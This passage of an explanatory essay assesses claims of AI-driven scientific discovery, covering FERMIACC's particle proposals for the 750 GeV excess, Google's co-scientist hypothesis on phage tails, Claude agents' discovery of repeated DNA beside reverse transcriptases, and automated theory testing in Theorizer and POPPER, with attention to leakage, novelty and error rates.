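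The reasoning behind the gluon coupling is circular. The system first assumed a value of 0.00003 to get enough production, and worked out that A's coupling to T must be about 10. It then used that 10 to calculate the gluon coupling and got 0.00003 again. BACON.5 did something similar in its first step, when it copied each wire's conductance from the current that the conductance was supposed to explain.

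The photon coupling is slightly more informative, because it follows from the coupling to T and T's electric charge. The system estimated that A would produce photon pairs at a rate of about 1 femtobarn (fb). At that rate, CMS's 2015 data would contain about three pairs from A, before allowing for pairs the detector missed. Strumia's fit to both experiments gave about 2.8 fb, so the estimate had the right order of magnitude. But the system had also chosen T's charge, so the agreement is weak evidence.

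The proposed particle, A, would have a natural width of only about 0.01 GeV, but a bump about 45 GeV wide fitted ATLAS's data best. For a particle that narrow, the local significance of ATLAS's excess was 2.9σ, compared with 3.9σ for the wide bump.

The particle A should also decay into a photon and a Z boson, or into two Z bosons. Strumia's formulas imply about 0.6 photon-Z decays and 0.09 ZZ decays for every decay into two photons, or rates of roughly 0.6 fb and 0.09 fb. The experimental limits at the time were 28 fb and 200 fb, so these were real predictions, but the experiments were far from sensitive enough to test them.

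T would have been a better target. It interacts through the strong force, so proton collisions should produce it in pairs at a rate that depends almost entirely on its mass. Physicists could look for those pairs whether or not the 750 GeV bump was real.

FERMIACC tested none of this. Its simulation covered only the photon pairs in the CMS search, and it left out T, giving A direct couplings to gluons and photons instead. Physicists often simplify heavy particles this way. But according to the system's own notes, the simplified version matched an earlier proposal in its database, and T was the only new part.

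Older data already provided an outside test of another proposal. To explain ATLAS's excess, FERMIACC suggested a particle that couples only to the hypercharge field, which is a mixture of the photon and Z fields. Colliding protons would have to produce such a particle through photons or Z bosons rather than gluons. Strumia's review had noted that data from the LHC's earlier, lower-energy collisions disfavoured this kind of production.

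### An octet scalar at 1.3 TeV

FERMIACC also tried to explain excesses that had attracted less attention. An ATLAS search had found a 2.8σ local excess in collisions that produced an electron and two jets, which are sprays of particles that start from a quark or gluon. The two jets had a combined mass of about 1.3 TeV. The ATLAS paper discussed four possible explanations, and FERMIACC proposed a fifth, an octet scalar, which is a spinless particle with the same kind of strong-force charge as a gluon.

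The system took the octet's mass from the bump. It chose the interactions so that collisions could produce the octet together with a W boson. The octet would decay into the two jets, and the W boson could supply the electron. The system set the interaction strengths so that the octet would decay quickly and give a fairly narrow bump.

The octet should also appear in at least three other kinds of collision:

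- Gluons should produce octets in pairs. Each octet would decay into two jets, giving four jets in two pairs of equal mass.
- Since the octet decays into a quark and an antiquark, a quark and an antiquark should also be able to combine and produce it alone. This would give a two-jet bump with no electron.
- W bosons decay into muons about as often as into electrons, so a similar excess should appear in collisions with a muon.

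Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that searches for octet pairs would presumably constrain the proposal, but say it is compatible with the information in the ATLAS paper. They report no test of any of the three consequences. Testing pair production would be especially informative because its rate depends largely on the octet's mass and strong-force charge, so weakening the interactions that FERMIACC chose would not be enough to avoid a conflict with those searches.

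### Signals that were too small

Agrawal and colleagues describe six proposals in detail, and in three of them the simulated signal was too small to explain the excess. One was a 750 GeV scalar that decays into photons. The other two were for a CMS four-jet search that had found two local excesses of 3.9σ. In both proposals, a heavy particle decays into two lighter ones, which each decay into two jets.

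All three failed for the same reason. The system gave the heavy particle a weak coupling to gluons so that it would not decay into gluons too often, but a weak coupling also meant that collisions rarely produced it. Take the particle that decays into photons, and let g and p be its rates of decay into gluons and into photons. Production from gluons is proportional to g, and a fraction p/(g + p) of the particles decay into photons, so the signal is proportional to

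gp ÷ (g + p).

If p is 1, this is about 0.09 when g is 0.1, 0.5 when g is 1, and 0.91 when g is 10. A stronger gluon coupling always increases the signal, but by progressively less. The system preserved the intended share of decays by reducing the number of particles produced, and the critic still passed the proposals.

The simulations caught the mistake, which is a good reason to include them. These were single runs, and Agrawal and colleagues expect that feeding the results back into later proposals would help correct such problems. It probably would, but only by adjusting the coupling until the signal matches the excess. The better fit would be accommodation and would add little evidence for the particle.

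### Testable explanations of a fluctuation

These proposals are specific and mathematically consistent, and each forbids results that the Standard Model allows, so Popper would not have called them ad hoc patches. If A existed, for example, the bump at 750 GeV could not have disappeared with more data. But the bump was a statistical fluctuation, so the proposals for it had no real effect to explain. Even the proposal of the planet Vulcan started from a real anomaly, the departure of Mercury's orbit from Newton's prediction.

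A well-constructed explanation of an excess is not evidence that the excess is real. The hundreds of papers about the 750 GeV excess all relied on the same small set of photon pairs, so their number did not strengthen the case for a new particle, and neither do the agents' proposals. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the training text probably already covered the range of human explanations. That text very likely also included the news that the excess had vanished, but none of the critic's criteria covers whether an excess has survived further data.

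This matters more when a system can read every paper. Suppose physicists carry out 1,000 searches and only one covers a particle that exists. About 18 of the others will show, by chance, an excess with a global significance of at least 2.1σ, as ATLAS's did in 2015. A system that explains every such excess would propose particles for about 18 false alarms and one real signal, and all the proposals might look equally good.

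Agrawal and colleagues defend generating many theories by arguing that physics already has "altogether too many" that fit the data. Very heavy particles have almost no effect on collisions at the energies physicists can reach, so countless theories about them agree with present results. Agrawal and colleagues therefore want an "AI Fermi", which would sort through possible theories and test them against experiments, more than an "AI Einstein", which would find the right theory by thought alone.

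This is a reasonable goal, but in the examples the system generates theories much more than it sorts them. To sort theories, it would need to compare each one with searches other than the one that prompted it. Physicists call this recasting. *Collider-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, describes it as reusing a published search to set limits on a model the search did not originally cover. The first step is to reproduce the search's published result for a model it did cover. Substituting a new model is then fairly easy. Agrawal and colleagues leave both that first step and the checks against related searches to future work.

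Cruz-Martinez, Cuesta-Lazaro and colleagues (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, warn that such systems can supply "a hundred plausible-looking explanations for any apparent anomaly" and leave people to find the interesting ones. They think current systems lack taste, meaning a physicist's sense of which explanation is likely to hold up in new situations. Taste might help in choosing between explanations of a real effect, but human theorists still wrote hundreds of papers about the 750 GeV excess, and it took more data to settle whether that excess was real.

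Cruz-Martinez and colleagues think a more promising near-term use for these systems is to look for ways an analysis could be wrong, since people rarely have time to try many alternatives. In early 2016, for example, an agent could have refitted ATLAS's data with hundreds of background curves to see how often the bump remained.

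## An AI hypothesis about phage tails and an AI-found DNA repeat

Biologists sometimes test a language model with a question they have already answered themselves, and then have to work out whether the answer could have been available to the model. Particle physicists can avoid this problem by testing a proposal on collisions that have not happened yet. The problem affects two well-publicised claims of AI discovery, both about phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. In the first, Google's AI co-scientist proposed a mechanism that a London laboratory had confirmed but not published. In the second, agents running on Anthropic's language model Claude found an odd pattern of repeated DNA whose purpose is still unknown.

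### How a piece of DNA gets from one species to another

A typical phage has a capsid, a protein shell that holds its DNA, and a tail, which attaches to a bacterium and injects the DNA. The tail largely determines which species the phage can infect. Some stretches of DNA in bacterial chromosomes use phages to spread. When a phage infects the cell, these stretches copy themselves and leave in particles built partly from the phage's proteins. Biologists call one family of them phage-inducible chromosomal islands, or PICIs.

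In 2023 the laboratory of José Penadés described PICIs that make their own capsids and take only tails from phages, and named them capsid-forming PICIs, or cf-PICIs. Identical cf-PICIs turned up in several species. This was puzzling because a phage's tails normally suit the species it grows in, so a cf-PICI that took one of those tails should reach only that species.

Penadés, of Imperial College London, and colleagues solved the puzzle by experiment. They found that cells release cf-PICI capsids full of DNA but without tails. These capsids cannot infect anything alone, but outside the cell they join up with tails from the phages of various species. Changing the tail changed which species the resulting particles injected their DNA into, which is strong evidence for the mechanism. The team posted the work online in February 2025, and the journal *Cell* published it that September.

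### The question and the answers

Before releasing these results, Penadés gave the puzzle to the AI co-scientist. Thakur (2026), in *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next*, describes the system as a group of specialised agents based on Google's Gemini model. The agents generate ideas, criticise and compare them, and refine the best, while a supervisory agent coordinates the work. The system draws on scientific papers and can search the web and specialist databases.

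Google's *Towards an AI co-scientist* (2025) describes the prompt. It was a single page of background with two papers, the 2023 paper on cf-PICIs and one on computational methods for finding such elements in bacterial genomes. The question was why cf-PICIs, unlike other PICIs, occur in so many species, and what mechanism explains it.

Two days later, the system produced its hypotheses. The top-ranked one was that cf-PICI capsids interact with the tails of a broad range of phages. The next four were about how cf-PICIs insert themselves into different genomes, whether they enter cells by unusual routes, how helper phages and the environment affect their transfer, and whether they also travel by other means, such as direct contact between bacteria. Penadés told the BBC that he wrote to ask Google whether it had access to his computer. The company said it did not.

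The five answers differ in how much they rule out. If cf-PICIs depend on tails from different phages, a cf-PICI should not be able to enter a species when no tail suited to that species is present. But almost any result would be compatible with the idea that helper phages and the environment affect the transfer. The list also covers most of the steps by which DNA could get from one bacterium to another, so it was likely to include the right answer. The ranking of the tail hypothesis is therefore more impressive than its inclusion.

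### How much of the answer was already in print

*New Scientist* pointed out in March 2025 that the system had received much of the answer. The title of the 2023 paper describes a family of PICIs that "only steals bacteriophage tails to spread in nature". Penadés told the magazine that everything had already been published in separate pieces, and that the system had put them together.

We can check this by splitting the finding into statements and asking where each one came from:

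- cf-PICIs make their own capsids and need only tails from phages. This was in the 2023 paper.
- They occur in many species. This was in the question.
- A phage's tail largely determines which bacteria it can enter. This is in textbooks.
- cf-PICIs reach different species by using tails from different phages. This was the system's top hypothesis.
- The capsids leave the cell without tails and pick them up outside. This came from the experiments.

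The hypothesis follows fairly naturally from the three statements above it. The wording of the question also helped, because it asked why cf-PICIs spread more widely than other PICIs, and the paper supplied with it had explained that cf-PICIs, unlike other PICIs, need only a tail from a phage. Penadés's team summarised the match between the hypothesis and their results as the use of diverse phage tails to reach more hosts. That summary does not include the more surprising discovery, the release of tailless capsids.

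But the inference was hard enough that the laboratory did not draw it at once. According to *New Scientist*, the researchers had believed that a cf-PICI could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. If so, it would seldom meet a tail suited to another species, which gave them a good reason to doubt the correct hypothesis. The system may have found a way around this problem or simply overlooked it. We can't tell which from the hypothesis alone, because it would read much the same either way.

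### What counts as novel for a model that has read the literature

The laboratory's experimental results were not public when the system answered, so they probably have use-novelty, meaning that they played no part in forming the hypothesis. But the system did use the 2023 paper, which came from the same line of research and contained most of the premises. The tail hypothesis went one step beyond the supplied text. It is more accurate to assess the novelty of each statement separately than to call the whole hypothesis novel or not.

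Researchers call it leakage when a system has access to all or part of the answer before a test that should exclude it. The answer may be in a language model's training text. A model that searches the web can also find a result published after its training ended, and the people who write the prompt can reveal more than they intend. Even if they don't supply the answer, knowing it may affect which papers they attach and how they phrase the question.

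The case for the mechanism rests on the experiments with different tails, so it would be just as strong if the system had copied the idea from Penadés's own notes. But leakage weakens the case for trusting the system's next proposal. In Maher's coin-tossing example, someone correctly calls 99 tosses in advance, and we trust their prediction of the hundredth because luck could hardly explain their success. If they had seen a recording of the 99 tosses, that success would give us no reason to trust their next prediction.

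Some invented figures show how much partial leakage matters. Suppose a weak system, which only recombines the statements it is given, would rank the tail hypothesis first 40 per cent of the time, and a strong one 80 per cent. The success then only doubles the odds that the system is strong. Now suppose the supplied papers had not pointed towards the answer, and the weak system would succeed 2 per cent of the time and the strong one 30 per cent. The same success would multiply the odds by 15. Nobody knows the real figures for the co-scientist, but its success is surely closer to the first case because of the 2023 paper.

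An obvious control would be to remove that paper from the prompt, but the model may still have read it in training. A better comparison would be a model whose training ended before 2023, with web search turned off. It would also help to ask many questions. When a laboratory reports that the model solved a single puzzle the laboratory had already solved, readers can't tell how many similar trials failed and got no attention.

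The surest way to keep a machine from already having the answer is to ask it about something nobody has measured, or to score its theories against later papers. Thakur describes a test of the first kind, in which the co-scientist proposed existing medicines and other compounds that might treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. Researchers tried selected candidates on four lines of leukaemia cells. One compound, KIRA6, was most active against the KG-1a line, while two other lines were less sensitive to it. In an earlier study of liver scarring, two of three drugs of one type that the system recommended worked in laboratory-grown liver tissue.

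No model could have had access to those measurements in advance. But a compound can act on cells in a dish for many reasons, and the literature may contain strong hints about which compounds will. To judge the system, we would need to know how often compounds chosen by specialists, or by a simple search of the same papers, do as well. Penadés's laboratory has also begun to follow up some of the co-scientist's other ideas about cf-PICIs. A success with one of these would be better evidence for the system than the tail hypothesis, because this time the researchers did not know the answer when they wrote the prompt.

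### A repeat that an agent saw "by eye"

Anthropic's agents had no such puzzle to solve. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain that they chose reverse transcriptases, a family of enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, to test whether language models could notice oddities in genetic data. Biologists usually search such data with software that looks only for features they have specified in advance. People can spot other oddities, but they cannot read billions of sequences.

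Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, describes the search. The team gave agents running on Claude Mythos 5 one brief, which was to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion clusters of proteins. For each task, one agent planned and did the work and another reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks as they went. In 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, they recovered about 200,000 clusters of the enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and wrote 19 reports for people to read. (Anthropic's announcement rounds these figures to 950 agents, 21 hours, 3,500 candidates and 20 reports.)

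The most interesting report came from a side investigation, in which an agent reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before writing this up, the agent counted the repeats and checked known systems and published papers for anything similar. Yoon and colleagues named the result array-associated reverse transcriptases, or ART. It occurs in jumbo phages, which have unusually large genomes. It has three parts: the enzyme, a partner gene, and an array of units about 200 DNA letters long. According to Constantin, the arrays contain 3 to 21 copies of a short repeat.

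Chance is not a plausible explanation for such a pattern, even after such a wide search. If the repeated part were only 30 letters long, and the agents had examined 10,000 letters of DNA beside each of 200,000 enzymes, there would be about 10 trillion pairs of positions where two 30-letter stretches might match by chance. The probability that a given pair matches is one in 4³⁰, or about one in a billion billion, so the probability of finding even one exact match would be roughly one in 100,000. An array is even less likely to arise by chance because it has several evenly spaced copies.

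This calculation treats DNA as random letters, which it is not. Cells and viruses sometimes duplicate a stretch of DNA by mistake, and the copies can persist without doing anything useful. The pattern is certainly there, but the repeats may have no function. Under the definitions used so far, the array is an observation, because anyone with the sequences can see it directly, and the posit is whatever someone adds to explain it.

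### From a pattern to a mechanism

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), announced on 23 September, compares the system to CRISPR, which biologists also first noticed as an unusual repeat. It took them 20 years to establish what the CRISPR repeats were for. Researchers in Japan reported the repeats in 1987 without knowing their function. In 2005 several groups found that the stretches of DNA between the repeats matched the DNA of phages, which suggested that bacteria were keeping a record of past infections. An experiment confirmed this in 2007. Bacteria that survived a phage attack had added pieces of the phage's DNA between their repeats, and adding or removing such pieces changed which phages they could resist. Researchers began using CRISPR to edit genes several years later.

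Yoon and colleagues suggest that a set of distinct RNAs, read from the array, directs ART's reverse transcriptase. The suggestion is reasonable and has some theoretical grounds, though its support is mostly analogy. In bacteria, genes for reverse transcriptases often sit beside a gene for a partner protein and DNA that produces other kinds of RNA, and the cell uses all three together. Constantin adds that, by Anthropic's account, only a handful of known systems share ART's set of features, and all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. That is a small number to generalise from, and ART lacks the *cas* genes that accompany CRISPR arrays.

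The best evidence so far concerns RNA. Anthropic's scientists found that phages do transcribe the array into separate short RNAs. In published data from a phage that infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, these made up as much as 8 per cent of the phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection. That is a large share for such a short stretch of DNA. Jumbo phages have genomes of more than 200,000 letters, so even an array of 21 units would take up only about 2 per cent of one.

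This result has use-novelty with respect to the pattern, since the agent had picked out the array from the DNA alone and the RNA data might have shown that the array is never transcribed. The data make it much less likely that the repeats are leftovers with no function. But they do not show that the RNAs direct the enzyme, because the RNAs could be just as abundant if they controlled the phage's other genes or interfered with the bacterium's defences. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) quotes the team's statement that they "have not shown that the RT [reverse transcriptase] is active". They also had not shown that it works on these RNAs.

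The posit has consequences that a laboratory could test. The enzyme should be able to copy RNA into DNA, and it should bind RNAs from the array more readily than other RNAs. Disabling the enzyme should affect the phage in much the same way as deleting the array. If the units act as guides, replacing one unit with another should change what the system acts on, just as changing the tail changed which species a cf-PICI entered. Anthropic has its own laboratory, where human scientists do the experiments, and says work on ART's main function is continuing. The team posted its paper to the preprint server bioRxiv on 11 October, and ART's function was still unknown five days later, according to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026).

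A human-led search had recently gone further with a similar find. MIT's *An ancient RNA-guided system could simplify delivery of gene editing therapies* describes how Feng Zhang's team started with the part of a CRISPR protein that binds its guide RNA and looked for other proteins with a similar part. The search led to a system called TIGR-Tas, which also has an array of repeats, and the team then showed that RNAs from the array guide the proteins to matching DNA. Zhang's team had a reason to expect guide RNAs from the start because it had searched for a feature with a known function, while the agent that found ART had only the repeats.

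Other AI systems have stopped at a similar point. Thakur describes one called Robin, which suggested measuring gene activity in cells treated with a drug candidate for an eye disease. The measurements showed that the gene *ABCA1*, which helps move fats out of cells, had become more active. A second drug had the same effect, which makes the pattern more reliable but does not prove that either drug works through *ABCA1*.

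### The biologists' objections

Several biologists objected to Anthropic's use of the word "discovery". *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an *MIT Technology Review* article, reports a widely shared post in which the biologist Lucas Harrington argued that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what it does. The head of the drugmaker Eli Lilly endorsed the post. Harrington wants AI companies to set a high standard now, so that people will appreciate it when an AI does find a fundamentally new mechanism.

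Recul reports that others made related points to CNN. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota called the results preliminary and noted that they neither demonstrate gene editing nor explain what is happening. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin called such systems "really good at grunt work when orchestrated by experts in the field" and pointed out that four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre of King's College London was more impressed, because an agent had taken a broad direction and judged for itself what mattered in the data, but he agreed that most of the work is in turning an interesting pattern into useful knowledge. Zhang, who had reviewed the paper for Anthropic, called the finding "genuinely intriguing" and worth investigating further.

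Harrington is right about the evidence, since nobody has yet tested the explanation. That does not mean the pattern was easy to find. Reducing 200,000 candidates to a few worth studying is real scientific work, as the *MIT Technology Review* article acknowledged, and nobody had set software to look for this array. Anthropic was also open about how little it knew. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the system's "biotechnological utility (if any)" was not yet clear. But the repeated comparison with CRISPR encouraged readers to expect a mechanism that the data do not show.

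### Who saw the repeats first

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, objected that his team had already found the pattern. According to Bot Mutiny, he told the *New York Times* that he first came across the enzymes in 2022 and that his team had studied them for four years under the nickname "jumbotrons". He also said the team had known about the repeats for more than a year. The team had published none of this. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), which reprints the *Times* article, notes that the team had been sharing its research with Claude. Mestre was concerned that Anthropic had used this information to train later models.

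Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work describing ART, that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts, and that its molecular biology team had no access to them. Its announcement had already acknowledged that earlier studies identified the enzyme itself. Mestre later told CNN that the two findings were essentially the same. Recul reports that he does not accuse Anthropic of deliberately taking his work and accepts that he cannot show that it did. He thinks it more likely that the search relied on more existing knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies.

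Anthropic's technical paper partly supports his point about human direction. Bot Mutiny quotes the paper as saying that the search ran "without human intervention" until the agents delivered their reports, but that afterwards "the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code". The agents therefore deserve most of the credit for finding the pattern, and the authors share the credit for the analysis. Amodei's summary was that Claude had found the system "mostly, though not entirely".

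The record of the search favours Anthropic on the question of leakage. Yoon and colleagues used the session transcripts to show that Claude noticed the array by reading its DNA, and they traced this to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. The repeats were in the database, so we need not suppose that the model remembered them from someone's drafts. But the transcripts record only what the agent did during the search, so they cannot show whether something in the training text had made that enzyme seem worth a closer look. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer at the Gladstone Institutes, told the *Times* that many people in the field know about these systems, so hints could have reached the model without coming from any user's transcript.

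Anthropic could test for leakage fairly easily. It could cut Mythos 5 off from the database and the web, name the enzyme, and ask what lies beside its gene in jumbo phages. A correct description of the array would be strong evidence of leakage. A wrong answer would be reassuring but not conclusive, since text can influence a model even if the model can't recite it. Repeating the whole search several times would show whether agents reliably pick out the same array or found it once by luck.

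The array exists whichever side is right. If the Copenhagen team noticed it separately, it has been observed twice, although both teams may have relied on some of the same public sequences. As with the phage tails, leakage would mainly reduce what we can learn about the AI from its success. Experiments have already supported the explanation for cf-PICIs, but none has yet tested the one for ART. Yoon and colleagues published their suggestion about RNA before anyone had published a test of it, so a successful prediction would count for more than the co-scientist's did. Mestre's unpublished work could complicate this. If his team has already learned what the system does, its results could independently check the suggestion, provided the team can show what it knew and when.

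## Automated tests of generated theories in Theorizer and POPPER

Biologists have tested the hypothesis about phage tails and may soon test the one about ART, but a language model can write thousands of hypotheses in the time one such experiment takes. Cornelio, Ito and colleagues (2025) call this a verification bottleneck in *The Need for Verification in AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*. They argue that the hard part is now telling formulas that merely fit the data from scientifically meaningful ones. Two systems automate some of this verification. Theorizer, from the Allen Institute for AI, writes theories and compares their predictions with papers published later. POPPER, from researchers at Stanford and Harvard, tests a hypothesis by checking its consequences against existing data.

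### Theories written from research papers

Jansen, Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Literature-Driven Scientific Theories at Scale*, treat a theory as a set of laws, each with a scope (the conditions under which it should hold) and a list of evidence. A user asks Theorizer for a theory of some subject. The system finds up to 100 relevant papers, a cheap language model extracts the results that bear on the question, and GPT-4.1 writes theories from the extracts and then revises them. A good theory should meet five criteria:

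- specificity: its laws make specific, testable claims;
- empirical support: the claims agree with existing evidence;
- predictive accuracy: later or held-out results support the claims;
- novelty: the laws go beyond what earlier papers state;
- plausibility: the laws have a reasonable rationale or mechanism.

Specificity is close to Popper's demand for testability, predictive accuracy to Lakatos's empirical progress, and plausibility to Schindler's coherence. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored the laws from 1 to 10 on every criterion except predictive accuracy, which needed a comparison with real results.

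The team gave the system 100 questions about AI and language processing, and it wrote 2,856 theories using 13,744 papers. They prompted it for accurate laws in some cases and novel ones in others. As a baseline, GPT-4.1 answered the same questions from memory.

To test a law, a language model first wrote about five predictions that should hold if the law was true. For each one it specified what experiment would count as a test, and which results would support or contradict the prediction. The system then searched papers from July to December 2025, and a model classified each paper as supporting the prediction, contradicting it or providing no evidence. This took 16,713 comparisons between a law and a paper, using 4,554 papers. A prediction's precision is

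supporting papers ÷ (supporting papers + contradicting papers),

and a law's precision is the average over those of its predictions that at least one paper tested.

| | Accurate laws, from memory | Accurate laws, from papers | Novel laws, from memory | Novel laws, from papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average precision | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Share of laws that any later paper tested | 45% | 51% | 4% | 16% |
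| Number of such laws | 515 | 467 | 34 | 121 |
| GPT-4.1's own estimate that the laws are true | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.76 |

When the prompt asked for accurate laws, GPT-4.1 did almost as well from memory as with the papers. These laws may have been safe predictions. If most papers on a new method report that it helped, their results will usually support a law of the form "adding X improves Y". Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often leave negative results unpublished. Their baseline comes from the same model, so it can't show how much this bias matters. Scoring a simple rule such as "new methods help" in the same way would show how much of the 0.90 requires no insight.

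Reading papers helped far more when the prompt asked for novelty. But the baseline's 0.34 rests on only 34 laws, and later papers tested only 16 per cent of the novel laws written from papers. The test therefore provides the least evidence about the laws that go furthest beyond current research. This seriously limits its use for posits, since few people will happen to run an experiment on an entity that nobody else has thought of. Le Verrier wrote to Galle and asked him to look for the planet instead of waiting for a relevant paper to appear.

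One of the team's own examples shows how loose the matching can be. The theory concerns tutoring programs with several simulated characters, such as a teacher and some classmates. Its posit is social presence, a sense that these characters are proposed to give students and that makes them more engaged. The system examined 14 later papers and gave the law a precision of 1.0.

All of that support came from one figure in one paper. Students in that study reached higher cognitive levels as the number of agents rose to four, and the levels declined beyond six. The judging model counted this as support for the predictions that a wider variety of roles increases engagement or social presence and that too many agents make learning less efficient. But the passage it quoted is about the number of agents, not the variety of their roles, and doesn't report engagement or social presence. The result suggests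 that a few extra agents help students, which could be true even if social presence had nothing to do with it.

### What a knowledge cutoff does to the test

A language model's training text should contain nothing from after its knowledge cutoff. GPT-4.1's cutoff is June 2024, a year before the first test papers, so it is very unlikely to have read the results it was predicting. The one-year gap is useful because a published cutoff does not guarantee that a model knows nothing from after that date, as *OracleProto* (2026) points out.

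Some tests of this kind leave no gap between the model's training cutoff and the papers used for evaluation. *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) compared AI-generated research ideas with papers published from June 2023 onwards, but the model that generated the ideas had a cutoff of December 2023, so its training data could have included six months of the papers it was supposed to anticipate.

The cutoff also determines how recent a model's legitimate knowledge is. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, scored five leading models on forecasting questions whose answers became known only after the models' cutoffs. Four of the five did better on the earlier questions, although they could not have seen any of the answers. Models' knowledge of the period just before their cutoff becomes less useful for later questions. Neither a drop in scores after a cutoff nor steady scores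 can therefore prove whether a model had been remembering answers.

In Theorizer's main comparison, the version with papers could use work published up to June 2025, while the version without them had no information from after June 2024. Some of the advantage from reading papers may therefore come from having newer information rather than from having evidence to work with. Rerunning the system with only papers from before June 2024 would separate the two effects.

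### How POPPER accumulates evidence

Theorizer has to use whatever tests other people have published, whereas POPPER runs its own. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, named it after Karl Popper. Given a hypothesis such as "gene X regulates substance Y", it starts from the null hypothesis, which is that no such relationship exists. It then works as follows:

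1. A design agent proposes something measurable that should hold if the null hypothesis is true, such as "the activity of X is unrelated to that of Y".
2. A relevance checker, which is also a language model, rejects the proposal if it does not follow closely enough from the null hypothesis.
3. An execution agent writes code to test the proposal on real data and reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the proposal is true.
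4. The system adds the result to the evidence so far. It accepts the original hypothesis if the total is high enough, and otherwise returns to the first step until it runs out of attempts.

Repeated testing makes false alarms more likely. If POPPER ran five independent tests and accepted the hypothesis whenever any p-value fell below 0.1, it would accept a false hypothesis 41 per cent of the time. It avoids this by converting each p-value into an e-value, a number that can't be negative and that averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. The conversion has an adjustable constant. With the setting that matches the team's published example, the formula is

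e = 1 ÷ (2√p).

A p-value of 1 gives an e-value of 0.5, 0.25 gives 1, and 0.01 gives 5. When a null hypothesis is true, p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average e-value is exactly 1.

An e-value works like the payout on a £1 bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, the bet is at best fair, so a gambler who stakes all the winnings on each new test cannot expect to make money, whatever rule they use for stopping. POPPER multiplies the e-values from successive tests, and if the null hypothesis is true, the product also averages at most 1. Because the product is never negative, reaching 10 more than a tenth of the time would push its average above 1. POPPER accepts the hypothesis when the product reaches 10, which keeps the rate of false acceptances to 10 per cent or less.

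Huang and colleagues show a run on the hypothesis that the gene *ZAP70* regulates the production of interleukin-2 (IL-2), a signalling protein of the immune system. The e-values below follow from the published p-values:

| What the agent looked for | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical binding between the ZAP70 protein and proteins in the IL-2 pathway | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
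| Correlation between *ZAP70* activity and IL-2 pathway genes across tissues | 0.0088 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| Effects on the IL-2 pathway of variants that change *ZAP70* activity | No result | – | 2.7 |
| Links between rare *ZAP70* variants and immune traits | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 61.5 |

The published total is 30.78, about half of 61.5, as it would be if the program counted the failed test as an e-value of 0.5. Both totals are well above 10, so POPPER accepted the hypothesis.

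Karl Popper wanted scientists to try to refute their own hypotheses, but the POPPER system tries to refute the opposite of a hypothesis and treats success as support for the hypothesis. If POPPER fails to refute the opposite, the hypothesis is merely unsupported, but the system prompts the model that writes the final summary to label it false.

### Error rates and power

The team tested POPPER on two datasets. TargetVal combines 22 biological tables with about 85 million records. Its hypotheses claim that a gene regulates either IL-2 or interferon-gamma, another immune protein, and the team checked them against approximate answers from laboratory gene-editing screens. DiscoveryBench has 86 hypotheses from published research in six fields, including sociology, economics and engineering. The team created false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of the data, which should remove any real relationship.

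The error rate is the share of false hypotheses that a method accepts, which should be at most 10 per cent. Power is the share of true hypotheses that it accepts. The table gives the error rate first and then the power:

| Method | DiscoveryBench | IL-2 | Interferon-gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 10% / 64% | 8% / 58% | 9% / 59% |
| POPPER without the relevance checker | 13% / 61% | 34% / 90% | 30% / 72% |
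| POPPER with p-values combined by an older method | 31% / 74% | 26% / 80% | 17% / 65% |
| A general-purpose coding agent | 8% / 38% | 0% / 1% | 0% / 2% |

POPPER kept its false-positive rate close to the 10 per cent limit and still found well over half of the true hypotheses. Without the relevance checker, it accepted about a third of the false claims about genes, even though the e-value calculations were the same. Replacing Claude Sonnet 3.5 with Claude Haiku 3.5 had an even larger effect, raising the error rate for IL-2 to 78 per cent.

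Nine computational biologists also worked on hypotheses about IL-2. Their accuracy did not differ significantly from POPPER's, but POPPER was 9.7 times faster and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests. The accuracy comparison is weak because the experts had only 18 tasks in total, nine with true hypotheses and nine with false ones, so a single mistake would change their accuracy on that group by 11 percentage points.

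### When the guarantee fails

The 10 per cent limit holds only if each proposal follows from the null hypothesis, and the *ZAP70* run arguably fails this condition. T cells, a type of immune cell, use *ZAP70* and produce IL-2, so tissues with many T cells will tend to show high activity in both *ZAP70* and IL-2 pathway genes, whether or not one regulates the other. Biologists know from other work that *ZAP70* does help T cells to make IL-2, so POPPER reached the right answer. But the same kind of correlation could have led it to accept many genes that are active in T cells but have no effect on IL-2.

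Shuffled data are unlikely to reveal this weakness, because shuffling removes misleading correlations along with real effects. In actual research, a false hypothesis often has a misleading correlation behind it, so the measured error rates are probably lower than they would be in real use.

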